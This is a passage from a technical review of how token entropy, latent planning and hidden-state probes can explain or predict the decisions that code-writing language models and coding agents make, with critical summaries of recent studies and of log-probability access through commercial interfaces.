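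The evidence is stronger where nearly every change to a token has the same effect. In a C task, Qwen3-Coder had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a user's input. At least 70 per cent of the mutations to values in the prompt's worked examples changed the result, and the model no longer checked the input character by character. In a similar Python task, the original program was insecure, but most mutations to the phrase "user ID" or to the example value `aBc123` led the model to add a check that the ID contained only letters and digits.

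## What do these signals leave unexplained?

Sternfeld and colleagues could partly predict whether a program would work and be secure before the model had written any of it. If some choices are already fixed by then, the token that reveals a choice may have a probability near 1. The low entropy at that token wouldn't show when the choice was fixed or what fixed it.

### Choices that come before their tokens

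Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for tokens that Gemma-2-2B Instruct chose in advance when writing Python programs. They split the model's internal vectors into features, which are directions that each tend to stand for one concept. To count as part of a plan, a feature had to promote a token that the model wrote only later. Suppressing the feature early also had to remove that token from the program and change both the next token and at least one token after it.

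In one task, the function has to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, and Gemma's solution starts with `digits.sort()`. A feature promoting `sort` was active before the model wrote `digits`. With this feature suppressed, the model wrote `max_num =` instead, never sorted the list and failed the tests. Someone comparing the probabilities of `digits` and `max_num` would probably see a harmless choice of name, although that choice decides whether the program sorts. By the time the model writes `sort`, that token could be nearly certain.

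Another of their examples is less convincing. For a function that computes tetrahedral numbers, they trace the plan for a `2` in the formula back to the word "find" in the prompt. But the model processes text from left to right, and "find" comes before "tetrahedral" in the benchmark's usual wording, so the model can't have planned the formula at "find", before it reached the word that identifies it.

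Of 60 tasks that the model solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, in which a feature mattered only immediately before its token. The other 36 fit neither category. The researchers also found no planning when the same model completed a rhyming couplet, although an earlier study had found planning when Claude 3.5 Haiku did so. Haiku's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, and suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the line end in "habit".

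In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested whether a planned word affects the words before it. Their prompts include "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Amplifying them helped models that had chosen the wrong article, but amplifying random features did not. The planned noun therefore helps to explain the article before it. The same question applies to the `import` lines at the top of a program, which precede the code that needs them.

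Planning over longer distances was rare. On rhyming couplets, the Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but did not choose the preceding words to suit it. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also reports that internal states predict tokens much less well the further ahead they are.

Information about a future token may also be present without having any effect. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show that the largest models in three families encode the coming rhyme at the line break. They replaced the internal state there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, at the best layer, 63 per cent of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, hardly any did, because these models take the rhyme from the rhyme word instead. Three attention heads in Gemma put at least 95 per cent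 of their attention on the rhyme word, but replacing the output of all three changed almost nothing, while replacing that of five heads changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of cases.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on the internal state of Qwen3-4B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. On 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, the probe predicted whether the model's first program would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after the linear effect of prompt length was removed from the internal state. Much of the probe's performance could come from detecting task difficulty. The tasks range from easy to hard, and predicting failure on the hard ones will usually be correct, whether or not the model has planned any code. Di Cicco also limited every answer to 1,024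 tokens, so the probe may partly detect tasks that need long answers.

Even when a model plans, the plan can't hide a choice entirely. The network computes the same distribution from the same text, apart from numerical noise, so if two sampled programs differ, the draw of some token made them differ. For programs sampled from the raw distribution, the expected entropies of all the steps add up to the entropy of the whole program:

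$$H(\text{program}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}[H_t]$$

If a model sorts the list in half of its programs, the steps up to and including that choice must together have at least 0.69 nats of entropy on average. If they have almost none, nearly every sample makes the same choice, and the prompt and the model's training have to explain it. A high-probability token shows that the earlier text left few likely alternatives. The step may still have required a lot of computation, and the network may still represent other options. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that hidden states preserve information about correct continuations that the model did not use.

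### What training does to the numbers

After pretraining, a token's probability is roughly an estimate of how often that token follows similar text. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning then change the probabilities according to other criteria, such as whether an answer is helpful or passes a test.

Suppose a model can't tell from a vague prompt whether it needs `<` or `<=`, and that `<=` is right in 60 per cent of such cases. A calibrated model would give `<=` a probability of 0.6. A model that only maximises its reward should always write `<=`, because this succeeds most often. It would then give `<=` a probability of 1, even though `<=` is still right in only 60 per cent of cases.

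Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ and an expected reward $r(v)$ for token $v$, the best distribution for a single choice is

$$p_{\text{new}}(v) \propto p_{\text{old}}(v)\,e^{r(v)/\beta}$$

With rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 and $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of `<=` rises from 0.6 to 0.92, which is still far too confident. This example shows how training could damage calibration, but not how much it does in practice. Lin and colleagues note that post-training often makes calibration worse.

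Measured entropies don't follow this simple picture, however. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the base version of Qwen3-14B on maths problems, rewarding answers that passed an automatic check. They had the trained model write new answers and calculated the entropy at every position under both the base and trained models. Of the fifth of positions with the highest entropy, 86.7 per cent were the same for both models, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. Training therefore mostly preserved where the model was uncertain. It changed entropy most at positions where it was already high, and tended to raise it there.

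The rise probably depends on the training algorithm. The one used here had no penalty for departing from the original model, and it limited increases in a token's probability less strictly than usual. Wang and colleagues think the looser limit promotes entropy at uncertain tokens. They also hypothesize that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, pushes nearly all the probability onto one token. A tool that flags uncertain steps using a threshold fitted before training may flag too many or too few afterwards, even if the ranking of the steps barely changes. The threshold has to be fitted again for each version of a model.

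Instruction tuning may strengthen one of several competing plans, which would lower the entropy at the tokens where the plans diverge. One clue comes from Nainani and colleagues, who tested Gemma-2-2B on 24 tasks selected because its instruction-tuned version could solve them. The base version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral numbers, the base model had features for a correct formula and for an incorrect one with a minus sign. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it produce the correct formula.

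#### Training on the uncertain tokens

Wang and colleagues also restricted training updates to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, as Shi and Gao did for circuit descriptions. The gain grew with model size. The table gives the average score on six maths benchmarks.

| Base model | Updates on all tokens | Updates on the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
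| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

The 32-billion-parameter model also did better on LiveCodeBench, although its training data was mainly maths. Updating only the other four-fifths of tokens worked much worse. This is partly expected, because the update for a token shrinks towards zero as its probability approaches 1, so most of these tokens contribute little to training.

The paper calls high-entropy tokens "forks", but it did not replace individual tokens and compare the outcomes. Its evidence is that lowering the temperature at high-entropy tokens hurt performance more than lowering it elsewhere. A lower temperature can hardly affect a token that already has nearly all the probability, so this difference would appear even if the choice made at many of the uncertain tokens did not affect the answer. The experiments support using entropy to decide which tokens to train on, but they don't establish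 that a particular uncertain token determined an answer.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, describe a clearer case in a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters. They trained it to add numbers of up to a certain length, then gave it longer ones. The model was unusually uncertain at the few tokens where it had to process the extra digits, and a mistake there always led to a wrong sum. Reinforcement learning worked better when they relaxed the penalty for departing from the original model at tokens where that model was uncertain. But they counted a token as critical only if it was both decisive for the answer and uncertain, so the study can't show how many decisive tokens the model predicted confidently.

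### Reasoning before the code

Many models now write a long passage of reasoning before the program, which can lower the entropy of the code without making the program more predictable. Suppose half of a model's reasoning passages conclude that the upper bound is inclusive and half that it is exclusive. After either conclusion, the model gives the matching operator a probability of 0.98. The entropy at the operator is then 0.10 nats, compared with 0.69 for a model that writes no reasoning and splits its probability evenly between the two operators. Both models still use each operator in about half of their programs, but most of the first model's uncertainty is now in the reasoning.

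Measurements of reasoning text fit this idea. Wang and colleagues examined over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition maths problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth exceeded 0.672. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" had the highest average entropy, while fragments of source code were among the tokens with the lowest. But code is also mostly predictable in models that don't reason first, so reasoning may not be the reason for the low values.

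*AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to programming, with more than 3,000 original problems covering 27 algorithms. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale solved 92 per cent of problems that need no optimisation, such as searching, but only 49 per cent of those that need methods such as dynamic programming, which builds a solution from smaller subproblems. Sun and colleagues measured entropy around words that signal a change of approach, such as "wait" and "but". They conclude that models abandon correct approaches because of low-entropy tokens that the solution needs. But entropy near a change of approach can't establish what caused the change. Testing the cause would require replacing the tokens and letting the model continue.

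Neither Wang and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues compare the entropy of the reasoning with the entropy of the program that follows. A direct test would run one model on the same programming tasks with and without reasoning and compare the entropy of the code. The model would also need to write several programs from each fixed reasoning passage. If programs written from the same passage agree with one another but differ from those written from other passages, the reasoning determined which program the model wrote.

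The methods from earlier sections can be extended to the reasoning, since it also consists of tokens. Comparing several programs works if the model generates new reasoning for each one. Rollouts can start from a token in the reasoning, as in Pang and colleagues' experiments on financial documents. These rollouts take much more compute, because each has to generate the rest of the reasoning as well as the code.

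### Probabilities from commercial models

OpenAI's interface reference lists log probabilities as an optional extra for the text of a response. The same list offers the reasoning only in encrypted form, and it doesn't include attention weights. Users of OpenAI's developer forum report that availability depends on the model and the settings:

| Model | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20 alternatives per token | Works |
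| GPT-4.1 | 1 alternative, fixed output format | Works |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 alternative, reasoning off | Works |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 alternative, reasoning off, fixed output format | Empty list |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 alternatives, reasoning off | Works |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 alternatives, reasoning off | Fails |

The results for GPT-5.4 come from *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 from the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, and the one for GPT-4.1 nano from *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. These are individual tests, and newer models may behave differently. According to an older thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models had not returned log probabilities since o1-preview. In the later tests, some did, but with reasoning turned off, so users who want the probabilities may have to study a model in a mode they wouldn't choose for hard problems.

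Token probabilities are also available from providers other than OpenAI. Bouchard and colleagues, for example, obtained them from three Gemini 2.5 models. But an interface that returns only the most probable tokens gives an incomplete entropy. If the 20 listed tokens have a combined probability of 0.95, the unlisted ones add at least 0.15 nats to the entropy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, they could add as much as 0.73 nats if they shared the remaining 0.05 equally. The margin is unaffected because it uses only the top two tokens.

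A user without access to probabilities can still generate several programs and compare what they do. Sharma and David's comparison worked about as well without the model's probabilities as with them. Self-written tests don't need probabilities either. But sampling often misses unlikely alternatives. If the right operator has a probability of 0.02, it has only a 33 per cent chance of appearing in 20 samples.

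Another option is to give the finished code to a small open model and record that model's signals, as Gros and Devanbu did with GPT-4o's programs. This can help find errors, but the small model's uncertainty isn't GPT-4o's, and its attention weights can't show which part of the prompt GPT-4o used.

### From short functions to coding agents

Most of the experiments on these signals use open models with fewer than 35 billion parameters and Python functions of a few dozen lines at most. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning was reliable at 14 billion parameters but weak or absent in smaller models of the same family, so results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Size alone doesn't reliably predict behavior either, since Gemma-3-27B behaved differently from two larger models in the rhyme experiment.

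Coding agents add another difficulty because they read files, edit them and run tests over many steps. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) studied 22,714 runs, with a median of 52 steps, by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks from real repositories. Probes on the models' hidden states predicted, with an AUROC of up to 0.83, whether the current code passed its tests. On a benchmark they weren't trained on, the probes for full and partial correctness still reached 0.63 to 0.78.

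Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the code would pass some steps later. The table gives approximate AUROCs for Laguna-XS.2.

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues interpret their probe results as evidence that agents anticipate their future programs up to about 25 steps ahead. At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. The median run contains only two edits, and the code keeps its label between edits, so the program 25 steps later is often the same as the current one. A probe that recognises the program's present state will then predict its future state too. Recognising that a task is easy would also help the probe at any distance. Predicting only edits that change the test result, and comparing runs on the same task, would be a better test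 of planning. Silva and colleagues also caution that the probes don't show whether the agents use this information.

An agent that runs tests can also correct a bad choice, which should make single tokens less decisive, though how much less depends on the model. When Di Cicco gave Qwen3-4B the error messages from its 266 failed programs, the model fixed only 20 within four further attempts, so its first program nearly always determined the result. A stronger agent may recover from a wrong operator but lose many steps by opening the wrong file. A display of entropy within the final code would not include the choice of file.

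Mapping the decisive tokens of an agent's run with rollouts would be extremely expensive. Silva and colleagues saved a hidden state for every fifth generated token, 22.4 million in all, so an average run contains about 4,900 generated tokens. With three candidates per position, 20 rollouts from each, and half the run still to come on average, the model would have to generate

$$4{,}900 \times 3 \times 20 \times 2{,}450 \approx 720 \text{ million}$$

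tokens to analyse a single run. Every rollout would also need its own copy of the repository in which to edit files and run the tests.
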